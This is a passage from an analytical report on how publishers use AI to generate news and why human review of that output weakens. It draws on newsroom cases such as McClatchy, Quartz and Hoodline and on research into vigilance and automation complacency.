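McClatchy's reasons for the cuts are unclear. *McClatchy Guts Newsrooms Nationwide Months After Controversial Push to AI* (Patton, 2026) quotes a management memo saying that consumer revenue had fallen by 41% while spending on local news had stayed flat. A person close to the decision told *The New York Times* that the cuts were not about AI. But Mills Rodrigo reports that when the Idaho union formally asked, the company said that inability to pay wages was not the reason either. Within days of the layoffs, McClatchy announced three editors for a new AI-powered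 "Content Innovation Lab", according to a former *Kansas City Star* journalist quoted in *Here's How Kansas City Star Slowly Transitions Into AI Slop* (2026), a post on the local blog Tony's Kansas City.

In November, McClatchy executives presented a restructuring plan called Project Catalyst. They told staff that paid digital subscriptions had fallen by 17% in a year and unique visitors by 39%, according to *After gutting newsrooms, McClatchy plans to rebuild itself around AI* (Keierleber, 2026). Jeff Dorsey, the chief operating officer, wanted to take "repeated tasks off of humans" and automate "non-core as well as core functions". The plan includes four new websites, on crime, coastal living, the outdoors and college sport, as part of a push into lifestyle sites with AI-generated articles and sponsored content. Dorsey said the project could "provide cash, frankly, to keep the business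 afloat". Debt payments already take up much of the company's profit, according to *McClatchy unveils Project Catalyst AI strategy after newsroom layoffs* (Abu-Fadel, 2026).

McClatchy changed its AI notices, removed public guidelines, resisted a broad review clause and cut its staff, but this evidence does not show that it has replaced its reviewers with software. Nobody outside the company seems to know how many AI drafts each editor reads or how long they spend on them, before or after September. The November plan, as reported, does not mention dropping review.

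The staffing figures do make lighter review likely. The *Idaho Statesman* lost ten of its 18 reporters and three of its four editors, so unless editors elsewhere in the company share the work, the remaining editor has almost twice as many reporters to oversee as each editor had before. Any AI drafts would add to that workload. Ariane Lange, an investigative reporter at the *Bee*, had predicted in the spring that its editors would be "even more swamped than they are now".

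### MSN, Brown Brothers Media and Quartz

Microsoft's news site MSN carries stories from other publishers. Until 2020, contract staff chose many of the stories and edited headlines and pictures. That year Microsoft ended the contracts of about 50 of these workers in the United States, as *The Seattle Times* reported, and software took over much of their work. Microsoft also stopped using a British team employed by the news agency PA Media.

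In August 2023, a travel guide on MSN recommended the Ottawa Food Bank as a tourist attraction and suggested that visitors consider going on an empty stomach. Microsoft said the guide came from a combination of algorithms and human review, so either nobody had reviewed the page properly or the reviewer had missed an obvious error. That October, beside a *Guardian* story about a young woman found dead at a school in Sydney, MSN put an AI-generated poll asking readers to guess whether she had died by murder, accident or suicide. Some readers thought *The Guardian* was responsible for the poll and demanded that its journalist lose his job.

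The error did some harm to Microsoft, which switched off such polls on news articles, but much of the damage fell on *The Guardian*, which had not made the poll and could not have stopped it. The 2020 dismissals may not have caused either error. They happened three years earlier, and the dismissed staff had mostly chosen and presented other people's stories, whereas these errors involved new material.

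Brown Brothers Media also promises, in its *Editorial Guidelines*, that human editors "review, fact-check, and approve all content" before publication. In *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire*, Dupré and Christian (2026) describe how the company bought legitimate news sites and filled them with AI content. They accuse it of plagiarism and using fake writers. The owners said their sites got 50 million page views a month.

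Brown Brothers Media credits most of its daily output to a publication's editorial team. Several people may really have worked on an article, but a reader who finds an error cannot tell which of them was supposed to check it. After publication, the company runs automatic scans for unverified citations and factual inconsistencies. The scans are a reasonable backup, but they should find little if editors have already fact-checked everything. The company's promise of review had apparently cost it very little before the investigation. Soon afterwards, the company stopped publishing, at least temporarily, as *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* (Dupré and Christian, 2026) reports.

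The output of Quartz, a business news site, gives a rough idea of the time available for a check. One reporter's byline appeared on at least 52 of its articles on 8 October 2026, according to *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter* (Waugh, 2026). The subjects ranged from the stock market and cybersecurity to the best dog breeds for children. Waugh estimates that the reporter produces about 20,000 words a day and describes most of the site's content as rewrites of other outlets' stories.

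In an eight-hour day without breaks, 52 articles leave this much time for each:

480 minutes ÷ 52 = 9.2 minutes

At about 385 words, an article takes around a minute and a half to read. The reporter would have less than eight minutes left to find the story, run the tool, compare the draft with the original and publish it. A reporter could do a quick comparison in that time if the source was a single short article, but could hardly check a claim about AI drug research against the underlying study, or learn much about so many subjects.

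The estimate has obvious weaknesses. The reporter may have worked longer hours, prepared articles in advance or had help from uncredited editors. Hobson (2026), in *Quartz after the obituary*, points out that the volume of articles is weak evidence of their accuracy and that AI-detection tools cannot prove how an article was written. Nobody has yet measured the error rate of these articles.

Quartz's previous owner, G/O Media, had published 22 AI-generated articles on the site in a day under the byline "Quartz Intelligence Newsroom", according to Aftermath's *G/O Media Is Publishing AI Slop Again*. The 2026 articles carry a person's name, so readers will assume that person wrote or at least checked them. Waugh found no biography, photograph or email address for the reporter on the site.

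### Losing the check without deciding to

The cost model explains why an organisation might want less checking, but managers rarely abolish review because of such a calculation. Three theories about organisations help explain how a check can gradually weaken while everyone still believes in it.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan examined the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. On several earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, which the design did not allow for. Each time, engineers and managers studied the damage and judged the risk acceptable, and each safe return seemed to confirm their judgement. Vaughan called this process, in which damage that would once have stopped a launch became normal, the normalisation of deviance.

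An editor can go through the same process in a few weeks. On a busy evening she approves an AI summary without opening the original story, and nobody complains. She does it again the next evening, and soon the whole newsroom reviews summaries this way. She has less chance of noticing the danger than the engineers did, because they could inspect the seals on recovered boosters, while she does not know whether a summary she never compared with its source contained an error.

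Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, described the pressures behind such a change in a 1997 article, *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society*. In his model, work has three limits, beyond which the organisation fails financially, the workload becomes unbearable, or there is an accident. Managers push staff to spend less and staff naturally try to reduce their workload. Both pressures lead people to cut corners, which moves the work closer to an accident. People notice costs and tiredness every day, but they may not know how close they are to an accident until it happens.

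McClatchy is under strong pressure to shorten the check. Its executives present falling revenue and traffic at company meetings, and its reporters complain about the extra work of checking drafts. A shorter check relieves both problems. The *Scaled Content Policy* calls for a quarterly audit to guard against this kind of "slow drift". The audit would provide some of the missing pressure to keep the check thorough, but only if somebody carried it out and acted on the results.

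Vaughan and Rasmussen explain how practice moves away from a rule. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan explained in 1977 why the rule may survive unchanged. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, they argued that organisations adopt many formal rules because outsiders expect them, and that having the right policies is part of what counts as being a well-run school or company. Following every rule closely would often be expensive, so organisations keep the rules, let daily work depart from them and avoid inspections that would reveal the difference. Meyer and Rowan called this decoupling.

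This explanation fits promises of review very well. Readers, advertisers and Google can see a policy page and a byline, but they cannot see an editor compare a quotation with a recording. A publisher therefore gets most of the benefit from the policy page and byline, and measuring what share of errors its reviewers catch could only show that its promise was false. This would also explain why publishers that track page views closely rarely publish figures on their own checking.

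These theories fit most of the cases, but no publisher has released the records needed to test them, such as how long its editors spent on each item from month to month. Red Ventures and The Washington Post are exceptions. Both had seen poor test results before their AI content reached the public, so "drift" understates their responsibility.

### "Otherwise there would be no coverage"

Publishers can reasonably reply to much of this that comparing unchecked articles with checked ones is unfair if nobody would have paid for the checked ones. AP's automated stories covered thousands of companies that its reporters never had, and an earthquake alert is useful because it is published without waiting for an editor. Neil Chase, who runs the non-profit newsroom CalMatters, told CapRadio that generative AI can create "journalism that otherwise wouldn't exist". CalMatters uses AI more cautiously,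 to find leads in legislative data that reporters then follow up.

Many American counties need more local news coverage. Straight Arrow's *When AI reports the news, facts don’t always get in the way* cites Northwestern University research showing that 213 counties have no local news outlet and another 1,524 have only one.

If the cost model is adapted to this argument, an unchecked article does readers more good than harm when its value to them is greater than p times the loss from an error. With p at 5% and a loss of $1,000, the article has to be worth more than $50 to all its readers combined. An accurate report on a flood or a new school could easily be worth that to a town that would otherwise hear nothing.

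However, p may be much higher in such places. Prism News, which covers 84 counties, says that AI writes and publishes all its stories without human input. After floods in Gallup, New Mexico, it reported a local death that had happened in a different flood in a different year. It also reported a 2020 robbery as new, and people shared that story on Facebook about 250 times. Zachary Metzger, who directs the Northwestern project, thinks such errors are predictable. Where there is little recent reporting, the software draws on old stories and has no way to detect that they are old.

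Gallup also still had a weekly newspaper, a monthly magazine and two public radio stations in the area. Prism's story about a proposed data centre followed a report by the weekly and got the date of a council vote wrong. Readers were choosing between Prism and slower local reporting, and the police had to spend time telling them which to believe.

The argument is weaker for rewrites. Without McClatchy's tool, the *Miami Herald*'s readers would still have had the full story about the supermarket scales. A short version may suit some of them better, but it adds much less than a first report, so a smaller risk of error is enough to outweigh its value. The argument would also fail for much of Quartz's website, because other outlets had already published the stories.

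Publishers can still argue that cheap articles pay for expensive ones. Hobson thinks this is possible at Quartz, which still offers original newsletters and has made an investigative podcast about AI's demand for electricity. McClatchy made a similar case earlier in 2026, saying it had 35 more reporter positions than a year before, but by the end of September it had cut more than 70 jobs.

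## Why do the remaining reviewers miss errors?

The reporters missed a mistake when they checked the *Sacramento Bee*'s AI version of their own story, perhaps because, as Columbia Journalism Review suggests, the tool had added to their work. Lack of time explains some missed errors. But since the 1940s, psychologists have studied people who monitor machines and found that even trained, motivated people miss a lot, especially when there is seldom anything to find.

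### Looking for something rare

During the Second World War, radar operators on long flights over the Bay of Biscay watched their screens for blips that indicated German submarines. The longer they watched, the more blips they missed, according to *Workload Transition*, a book from the National Academies Press. The Royal Air Force asked for a study of the problem, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth devised the Clock Test.

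In Mackworth's test, a pointer moved around a blank dial one small step per second. Volunteers watched it for two hours and had to report the occasional jumps of twice the usual distance. They missed about 16% of these double jumps in the first half hour and about 26% in the second, after which their performance changed little. They did better with shorter sessions, with breaks and when somebody told them how they were doing.

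An editor who reads machine-written summaries for a whole shift has more varied work than Mackworth's volunteers, who watched a pointer, so her attention may last longer. But she seldom hears about an error she missed, so she gets less feedback than the volunteers could get.

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tested how the rarity of a target affects how often people miss it. They asked volunteers to search for a tool in cluttered pictures, a rough imitation of airport baggage screening. When half the pictures contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. They missed 16% when one picture in ten contained a tool, and 30% when only one in a hundred did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that trained radiologists and American airport security officers are also prone to this effect, and that researchers have found it hard to reduce.

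Airport Scanner is a game in which people search luggage for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The players seemed to adjust to how often each kind of item appeared. If editors do the same, someone who corrects clumsy sentences all day and sees a false quotation once a month will get good at finding clumsy sentences but be more likely to miss false quotations.

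One explanation is that people who rarely find anything start to answer "nothing there" too quickly. They catch some of their misses if they can go back and change the last answer. Another explanation is mind wandering, which Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They had 60 people search 1,420 times each for a letter T among Ls, and after a quarter of the searches they asked whether the person had been thinking about something else. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the difference in misses between rare and common targets.

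In the same experiment, when people's minds wandered, they took longer over pictures that contained no target. A manager who sees that an editor spent nine minutes on an article therefore can't tell from the time alone whether the editor checked it carefully or was distracted.

Rare errors are not always harder to spot. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found that even novices were no worse at spotting rare lesions than common ones, possibly because the task was fairly easy. Similarly, an editor who read the soccer report with WINNING_TEAM_MASCOT in its first sentence would probably have noticed the placeholder, however rare such faults were. Rarity should matter more when the error is hard to see.

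Adding reviewers who decide by majority vote can increase the share of errors missed if each reviewer misses more than half. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people who labelled images missed more than half of the targets when only 10% of the images contained one. If each of three reviewers independently misses 60% of errors, a majority vote misses 65%. A publisher does better if any one reviewer can stop an item, because an error then gets through only when all three miss it, which happens 22% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6).

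### Checking a machine that is usually right

The volunteers in those experiments did the searching themselves, but a reviewer of machine-written text has help from software that is usually right. Working with such software leads to automation complacency, the tendency to check a machine less closely the more reliable it seems.

In 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh used a simple flight simulator to test how well people monitor automation. Volunteers had to steer, manage fuel and monitor an automatic system that was supposed to handle engine faults but sometimes failed. They noticed only about a third of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, but about 80% when it alternated between more and less reliable. When monitoring the system was their only task, they noticed nearly all of its failures.

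The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) concluded that complacency occurs when other tasks compete for a person's attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not cure it. This is a problem for newsrooms that ask reporters to check AI drafts between their own stories. A reporter on deadline will naturally put the unfinished story, which needs work, ahead of an AI draft that probably doesn't.

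The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying difficulty in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, which was mainly about industrial plants. Engineers automate a job because a machine does it better than a person, then ask the person to check that the machine does it properly. They also leave the person whatever they could not work out how to automate. The operator's main remaining task is therefore to watch for rare faults, which Mackworth had shown people are bad at. Operators also lose the skills they no longer practise, although they need those skills to take over when something unusual goes wrong.

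*The GenAI Catch-22* (2026), a study of Norwegian newsrooms during the 2025 parliamentary election, applies Bainbridge's point about lost skills to journalism. Journalists who used AI to make quizzes said its errors were hard to detect and that checking facts outside their expertise took a lot of time. The study raises skill loss as a long-term risk but did not measure it.

Bainbridge's argument fits some newsroom jobs better than others. A reporter who used to write the short version of a story and now checks a machine's attempt is doing a leftover task, and may get worse at spotting what a good short version should contain. The argument fits editors less well because they have always reviewed other people's copy.

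### Did better AI make recruiters careless?

If people relax when a machine is reliable, a better machine could in theory lead to worse decisions. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested this with 181 professional recruiters, who each read 44 job applications and decided which applicants were good enough at mathematics to interview. The applications came from an international survey of adult skills, so Dell'Acqua knew each person's real score. Recruiters earned a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

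Some recruiters worked alone, and others got recommendations from software that was right about 75%, 85% or nearly 100% of the time. Those with software knew how accurate it was and had a few practice rounds with it. The results below are estimates adjusted for differences between the groups. They cover the last 32 applications and leave out recruiters who failed an attention check.

| Help received | Correct decisions | Followed the software | Seconds per application |
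|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | n/a | 20 |
| Software right 75% of the time | 75% | 53% | 30 |
| Software right 85% of the time | 74% | 74% | 19 |
| Perfect software | 85% | 85% | 19 |

Dell'Acqua concluded that recruiters with the better of the two imperfect tools were less accurate. But on the yes-or-no decisions, the gap was only one percentage point and could easily be due to chance. It was larger on a ten-point scale that also reflected the recruiters' confidence, but its statistical significance was borderline.

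The effect on time is much clearer. Recruiters with the 75% tool spent about ten seconds longer on each application, while those with the 85% tool took about as long as recruiters with no software. The experiment is therefore mostly evidence that a poor tool made people slow down, and there is less evidence that a good one made them lazy. Still, reviewers don't add much of a check if they take no more care over a machine's mistakes than they would when working without one.

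Collins (2024) points out in *Human-AI collaboration* that recruiters with the 85% tool would have been right 85% of the time if they had accepted every recommendation, but their own judgement lowered their accuracy to 74%. Collins would take recruiters out of such simple prediction tasks. He doubts that the accuracy result would hold up in a repeat of the experiment, though he is more optimistic about the time result. Besides seeing different accuracy figures, one group read that its tool had performed "very well" and the other that its tool had performed "well", so it is unclear what the recruiters were responding to.

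Unlike these recruiters, who could not look up an applicant's mathematics score, an editor can often open the press release or play the recording. An editor who does this can correct a tool that is right 95% of the time. One who relies on instinct may replace right answers with wrong ones, as the recruiters did. ESPN said that an editor, not the software, had made the mistake in its "Nuggets to win" headline.

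### Why generated text is hard to check

An awkward sentence is often a sign to an editor that the writer did not quite understand the subject. Text from a language model rarely contains such signs. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), participants compared pairs of texts, one human and one AI-generated, and found the human text easier to read in only about 30% of pairs. They also tended to assume the more readable text was the human one.

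Errors can look as plausible as the text around them. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) tested ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM on the kind of questions a reporter might ask about a set of documents, and 12 of the 40 answers contained a fabrication. One answer linked lawmakers' actions to Chinese policy, a claim that did not appear in the document it cited. Many laws do respond to Chinese policy, so a reviewer would have to read the document to discover the error.

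A citation may make reviewers less likely to check a claim. Columbia Journalism Review describes a study in which readers took the names of well-known news outlets in an AI answer as a sign of credibility, often without clicking on the links. Editors should be more suspicious than readers, but a busy editor could easily open the cited document, see that it is about the right subject and stop there.

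Checking a generated article properly means comparing each claim with its source, and a reviewer who did not do the reporting has to read the sources first. The time this takes depends mostly on the reader, so better software does not shorten it much. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) calculates the resulting limit on speed for GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI on professional tasks. Reviewing the work took experts about 28% as long as doing it from scratch, so an expert who reviews every output can work at most 3.6 times as fast, even if the AI is instant and never wrong. Once the experts also redid the work that failed, GPT-5 made them only 1.12 to 1.39 times as fast.

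Some errors are omissions, which reviewers can't find by checking what the text says. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), which is about legal drafting, points out that a lawyer can check that a citation is real by looking it up, but can find a missing precedent only by redoing the research. An editor has the same problem with an omission like Alex Morgan's farewell.

Even people who know the story accept a machine's mistakes. Wang, Lua and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools*, followed a student newsroom for 14 weeks as five students used an AI scriptwriting tool to turn the newsroom's articles into 26 short videos. The students had reported some of the stories themselves. They said they rewrote about half of each script, but they often accepted poor suggestions from the AI, such as overly positive language and meaningless phrases. Two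 professional television journalists who tried the tool did the same. Wang and colleagues think both groups treated the AI as the expert because making this kind of video was new to them.

The newsroom's editor did much better. She reviewed the videos at a weekly meeting, asked for changes and decided which ones to publish, and her criticism was essential to finding the errors. She had good conditions for reviewing, since the students made about two videos a week and she had not spent hours working on the script with the tool. She was also one of the researchers, so she had an unusual interest in what the AI got wrong. Nobody counted the errors she missed, so her catch rate is unknown.

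Presenting work more clearly does not necessarily help reviewers check it more accurately. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking the work of AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. When shown the usual long list of steps, people missed small errors that had large effects. The researchers then designed a display that set out what the task required and what the agent had assumed. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but they were not noticeably more accurate. A publisher that judged such a display by its editors' speed and opinions could miss that their accuracy had not improved.

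According to Lijo, consultants who used a language model on a business problem chosen to be just beyond its abilities finished faster than those without it, but were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer. They may have trusted the model too much. Or they may have had little reason to check carefully, because a wrong answer in an experiment would not harm a client. We can't tell from the published data which explanation is right.

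Much of this research may not carry over to working editors. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) warns that controlled studies mostly use artificial checking tasks. A volunteer with no byline to protect may try less hard than an editor. But volunteers also know they are being watched, and they only have to concentrate for an hour or so, while an editor has to do it every day. Doctors do have a lot at stake, yet *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that in one planted-error test, doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors.

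### How fewer errors can lead to less review

Reviewers mostly judge a tool by the errors they find in its output. If they stop looking carefully, they find fewer, and the tool seems to have improved. Their manager also sees the error count fall and may give them less time to review, which lowers the catch rate again.

The formula for published errors, N × p × (1 − r × d), shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a newsroom publishes 1,000 items a month and 5% contain a serious error. The supplier then improves the software, which reduces the share to 2%.

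| Stage | Faulty items | Share reviewed (r) | Catch rate (d) | Errors caught | Errors published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the improvement | 50 | 100% | 80% | 40 | 10 |
| Better software, same care | 20 | 100% | 80% | 16 | 4 |
| Better software, less attention | 20 | 100% | 40% | 8 | 12 |
| Manager cuts review by half | 20 | 50% | 40% | 4 | 16 |
| Reviewers relax further | 20 | 50% | 20% | 2 | 18 |

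Published errors rise from 10 to 18, although the better software would have cut them to 4 if the reviewers had stayed alert. Meanwhile, the number of errors in the manager's log falls by 95%. The log is the manager's only evidence, so each decision looks sensible at the time.

The catch rates in the table are invented, and the loop does this much damage only if the catch rate drops a lot. After the software improves, published errors stay below 10 as long as reviewers check everything and catch more than half of the errors. Wolfe's volunteers caught more than half even when tools were rare. In 1,000 pictures, they would have missed 16 of 100 tools when one picture in ten had a tool, and 3 of 10 when one in a hundred did. Their catch rate fell, but there were so many fewer tools that they would have missed fewer in total.

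The Airport Scanner figures are less reassuring. In 100,000 bags, an item with a frequency of 1% would appear 1,000 times, and players who missed 8% would overlook 80. An item with a frequency of 0.15% would appear 150 times, and players who missed 73% would overlook about 110. The comparison is rough because these frequencies are the cut-offs between the groups, not the averages. But it suggests that for very rare errors, a fall in attention could cancel out most or all of the improvement.

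Reviewers can reasonably check less as software improves. In Lijo's mathematical model, a reviewer searches each draft for as long as will minimize the total time spent, including time spent cleaning up after missed errors. Suppose an error takes five minutes on average to find, ten minutes to fix and 600 minutes to deal with if it gets out. If one draft in ten is wrong and the reviewer knows this, the best checking time is about 12 minutes, and about 0.8% of all drafts go out with an error.

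A reviewer who wrongly believes that only one draft in a hundred has an error will check for about 50 seconds, and about 8.5% of drafts will go out with an error, ten times as many. This reviewer looks more productive because each draft takes about 12 minutes less, including repairs, but once the clean-up is counted, each draft takes 33 minutes more. A reviewer who thinks errors are ten times as common as they are wastes only about seven minutes a draft.

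Lijo tested the effect of a wrong belief about the error rate, but on an AI reviewer, so the result is not direct evidence about people. The reviewer checked short briefs, each containing nine figures from company filings. When Lijo told it that the drafts had a tenth as many errors as they did, it checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs. When Lijo gave it the true rate, it let none through.

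Human reviewers can reach the same wrong belief without anyone misleading them. In the third row of the table, 2% of items are faulty, but the reviewers find errors in only 0.8%. If they take 0.8% as the true rate, they will think the software is two and a half times as reliable as it is. Lijo's reviewer also counts the whole cost of a missed error, whoever bears it. A publisher that bears only a small part of that cost has a reason to check even less.

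No newsroom in these cases has published figures that would show the whole loop, so it remains a plausible combination of separate findings. The error log from AP's 2014 trial presumably also got shorter over the quarter. Most of that was probably a real improvement, because Automated Insights kept fixing the program. But the editors had also read a great many nearly identical stories by then, and if they had begun to skim, they would have logged fewer errors for that reason too. AP could have distinguished the two causes by inserting a few known errors that a tired editor would miss.

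## How do the errors come to light, and how many do not?

A publisher that never tests its reviewers learns what they missed only if somebody notices the error after publication. In the best-known cases, that person usually did not work for the publisher. The table lists ten examples and roughly how long each error had been public before somebody exposed it.

| Case | Found by | Public for | What gave it away | What the publisher did |
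|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNET finance articles, 2023 | Futurism | Up to two months | "Earn $10,300" on a $10,000 deposit | Corrected 41 of 77 articles and paused |
| Gannett sports reports, 2023 | Readers | Under two weeks | Unfilled placeholders, repeated phrases | Paused the service |
| Hoodline crime report, 2024 | A reader | At least a few days | A murder charge against a district attorney | Reworded it and blamed a typo |
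| *Harper's Bazaar* (Netherlands) book list, 2025 | Author of a listed book | Not known | Wrong plot | Corrected it without explanation |
| *Chicago Sun-Times* supplement, 2025 | A book blogger | One day | Books that do not exist | Removed the section online, wrote a new policy |
| *Elle* and *Marie Claire* (Belgium), 2025 | The broadcaster VRT | Months | AI portraits of invented writers | Changed the bylines and added a notice |
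| Washington Post podcast, 2025 | Its own staff | Under two days | Invented quotations | Kept the podcast going |
| Amazon *Fallout* recap, 2025 | Viewers | Weeks | Wrong decade | Removed all its recaps |
| *New York Times* Poilievre quotation, 2026 | Not known | Over two weeks | Not known | Corrected it with an explanation |
| *Sacramento Bee* AI rewrite, 2026 | Not known | Not known | Merged accounts of different women (disputed) | Removed the line without a correction |

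Outsiders found seven of the ten. Even if staff found both of the errors whose discoverer is unknown, outsiders would still have the majority.

Outsiders may not find most errors, even though they account for most of the known cases. An outsider who finds an error often says so in public, whereas an editor can fix it without telling anybody. Suppose that of every 100 errors noticed, staff find 80 and outsiders find 20. If 5% of the staff's finds and half of the outsiders' become public, the known cases will include 4 errors found by staff and 10 found by outsiders. Outsiders would then account for 71% of the known cases, about the same share as in the table, although staff had found four times as many errors.

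The known cases are also biased towards errors that people can catch without the source material. Any reader can spot a placeholder or search for a book title, but would have to compare the Poilievre quotation with his speeches to tell that he had not said it.

Staff sometimes catch a fabrication through a clue outside the text. Tobitt's list of AI failures in journalism includes an April 2026 column in the *Mississippi Free Press*. The editor saw nothing odd in it until the author sent an invoice in a different name. In 2025, *Wired* removed an article by a supposed freelancer, Margaux Blanchard, after she made an unusual request for payment. The magazine later admitted that it had not fact-checked the article properly. Most content pipelines don't provide this kind of clue, because the software that writes the text does not request payment.

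### Signs that nobody read the text

A chatbot's reply left in a published article is hard to explain away. In July 2026, a Facebook post by the British local news site Bristol Live ended with the question "Would you like me to generate some alternative headlines for this story", and readers pointed it out in the comments. That May, a *Telegraph* article about Donald Trump and Xi Jinping included an offer of two extra subheadings to "maintain that authoritative, broadsheet pace". An April article on Space Daily, a site owned by Brown Brothers Media, began "Now I have all the verified sources I need."

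An AI tool's reply left in a published article shows that nobody read that passage properly in its final form, but it is weaker evidence that nobody checked the facts. At *Marie Claire Australia*, a reporter used AI to refine the wording of an article about a film of *The Odyssey*, and the published text included the tool's explanation of why one phrase "lands more naturally" than another. The publisher, Are Media, said its policy allowed this use of AI. The reporter may have checked every fact before asking for new wording, but rewording can change the meaning, so somebody has to read the article again after the last rewrite.

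The Space Daily article is stronger evidence because it began with the stray sentence, where anyone who opened the page would see it. Futurism reported it in September, so it may have been online for about five months. Brown Brothers Media says it introduced its current editorial standards in May, so the article does not show that the company broke its promise of human approval. The company admits that before then it used bylines that belonged to no real person and biographies with false credentials. *A Highly Trafficked Space News Site Invented a Fake NASA Engineer* (Tangermann, 2026) describes one such byline.

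Publishers can easily remove this sign. A filter that held back any text containing "Would you like me to" would have stopped the Bristol Live post without checking any facts. If such filters become common, leftover chatbot replies will become rarer even if editors read no more than they do now.

Repeated phrases are harder for an ordinary reader to notice. Someone who reads one local newspaper may see a phrase only once, so it took a search across many sites to expose the repetition in Gannett's reports. Repetition alone proves little, because newspapers legitimately share articles. Russell and colleagues found that the Associated Press was the most frequent source of duplicates in their collection of American newspaper articles. Their detector labelled 3.1% of exact copies as AI-generated, compared with 14.3% of articles that were similar but not identical. A slightly altered copy is therefore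 a better sign of machine rewriting than an exact one, though it does not show whether an editor read it.

People named in a story can recognise errors that other readers cannot. The Dutch writer Thomas Heerma van Voss saw that *Harper's Bazaar* had misdescribed his book in its list of the five best Dutch books of 2024. He asked ChatGPT what the book was about and got a similar description. Al-Sibai reports in *Police Say AI-Generated Article About Local Murder Is “Entirely” Made Up* that police in Bridgeton, New Jersey, denied that a murder described in an AI-generated article on the news aggregator NewsBreak had ever happened.

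People have less reason to object to an invented quotation if it is harmless. At least seven people, including the governor of Wyoming, confirmed that a reporter at the *Cody Enterprise* had quoted them saying things they never said. The newsletter Local News Industry Pulse reports that the story came out because CJ Baker, a reporter at the neighbouring *Powell Tribune*, thought some innocuous quotations did not seem right. The people quoted may not have seen the articles, or may not have minded the bland quotations.

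Nobody will object on behalf of an invented person. Outlets including *Forbes* and *Vice* quoted an apparently fake art therapist more than 30 times in 2026 before a service that connects journalists with experts removed her profile.

### Hoodline and the district attorney

Hoodline began in 2014 as a San Francisco neighbourhood news site with human reporters. Impress3 bought it in 2020, turned it into a national network, and began filling it with AI-generated articles in 2023. After an inquiry from Gazetteer SF, another local outlet, Hoodline publicly confirmed that it used AI.

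The articles ran under the names of invented reporters, at first with portraits and biographies. Hoodline later replaced these with a small "AI" badge beside the name, and the company had old copies of the pages removed from the Internet Archive. Zachary Chen, the chief executive of Impress3, defended the site, telling CNN's Hadas Gold that editors oversaw each article before publication and that Hoodline employed "dozens of editors" (*A national network of local news sites is publishing AI-written articles*). The Dallas Observer reports that he had also said dozens of human researchers helped with work such as fact-checking.

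On 8 October 2024, the office of Stephen Wagstaffe, district attorney of San Mateo County, California, posted on X that a 56-year-old man accused of killing a woman would be "held to answer on all counts". Hoodline turned this into an article headlined "San Mateo County DA Charged With Murder Amid Ongoing Search for Victim's Remains". The post began with the accused man's name, and according to Techdirt's *AI Sludge Local News Site Hoodline Falsely Accuses San Mateo DA*, the software probably read the account name, "San Mateo County District Attorney", as his title.

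Mike Masnick, who runs Techdirt and lives in the county, found the article through Google News. At first he believed it and wondered whether the office had handed the case to another prosecutor. He had not noticed the AI badge, and realised what had happened only as he read on.

Hoodline added an editor's note after Techdirt's article appeared, according to Futurism's *AI-Powered News Site Accidentally Accuses District Attorney of Murder* (2024). In the note, at the top of Hoodline's corrected *San Mateo County DA Charged With Murder Amid Ongoing Search* (2024), the company blamed a "typo" that had left out two words and created "ambiguity" about whether the district attorney and the accused were the same man. The new opening sentence does add two words, so that the district attorney now "charged" the man, "who" is being held. But the missing words do not explain the headline, which made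 the same accusation separately, while Techdirt's explanation accounts for both the sentence and the headline.

One article cannot show how Hoodline handled all the others, but this error was easy to catch. The headline alone should have made an editor open the source, a post of a few short sentences that would have shown the mistake. Either no editor saw the article or the editor did not compare it with the post. Hoodline did not say in its note which had happened, or what its dozens of editors do.

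The error was also unusually easy to expose because anyone can look up the name of a district attorney. If the software had confused two private citizens, Masnick would have had no reason to doubt the story. A similar case from 2026 also involved a public figure. Vescera (2026) reports in *Inside a Surrey 'local news' site run by AI* that Surrey Speak, a site in British Columbia, published false information about the Vancouver politician William Azaroff.

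### How many errors stay hidden?

A systematic search often turns up many more errors than anyone had reported. After Futurism complained about a few CNET articles, CNET's audit led to 41 corrections. In late 2025, Peter Vandermeersch, a former chief executive of the newspaper publisher Mediahuis Ireland, noticed AI-generated quotations in two of his own blog posts and did not correct them. When the Dutch newspaper *NRC* examined the blog, it found quotations it could not verify in 15 of 53 posts. CJR's *Polymarket’s AI is Feeding Users Fabricated Information* (2026) reports that researchers at the Tow Center checked the AI-generated news timelines on the betting site Polymarket and found many misattributed claims and references to news stories that did not exist.

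A search for further errors can also find none. After the technology site Ars Technica discovered AI-generated quotations in one of its articles in 2026, it reviewed recent work and found no other problems. It later dismissed the reporter.

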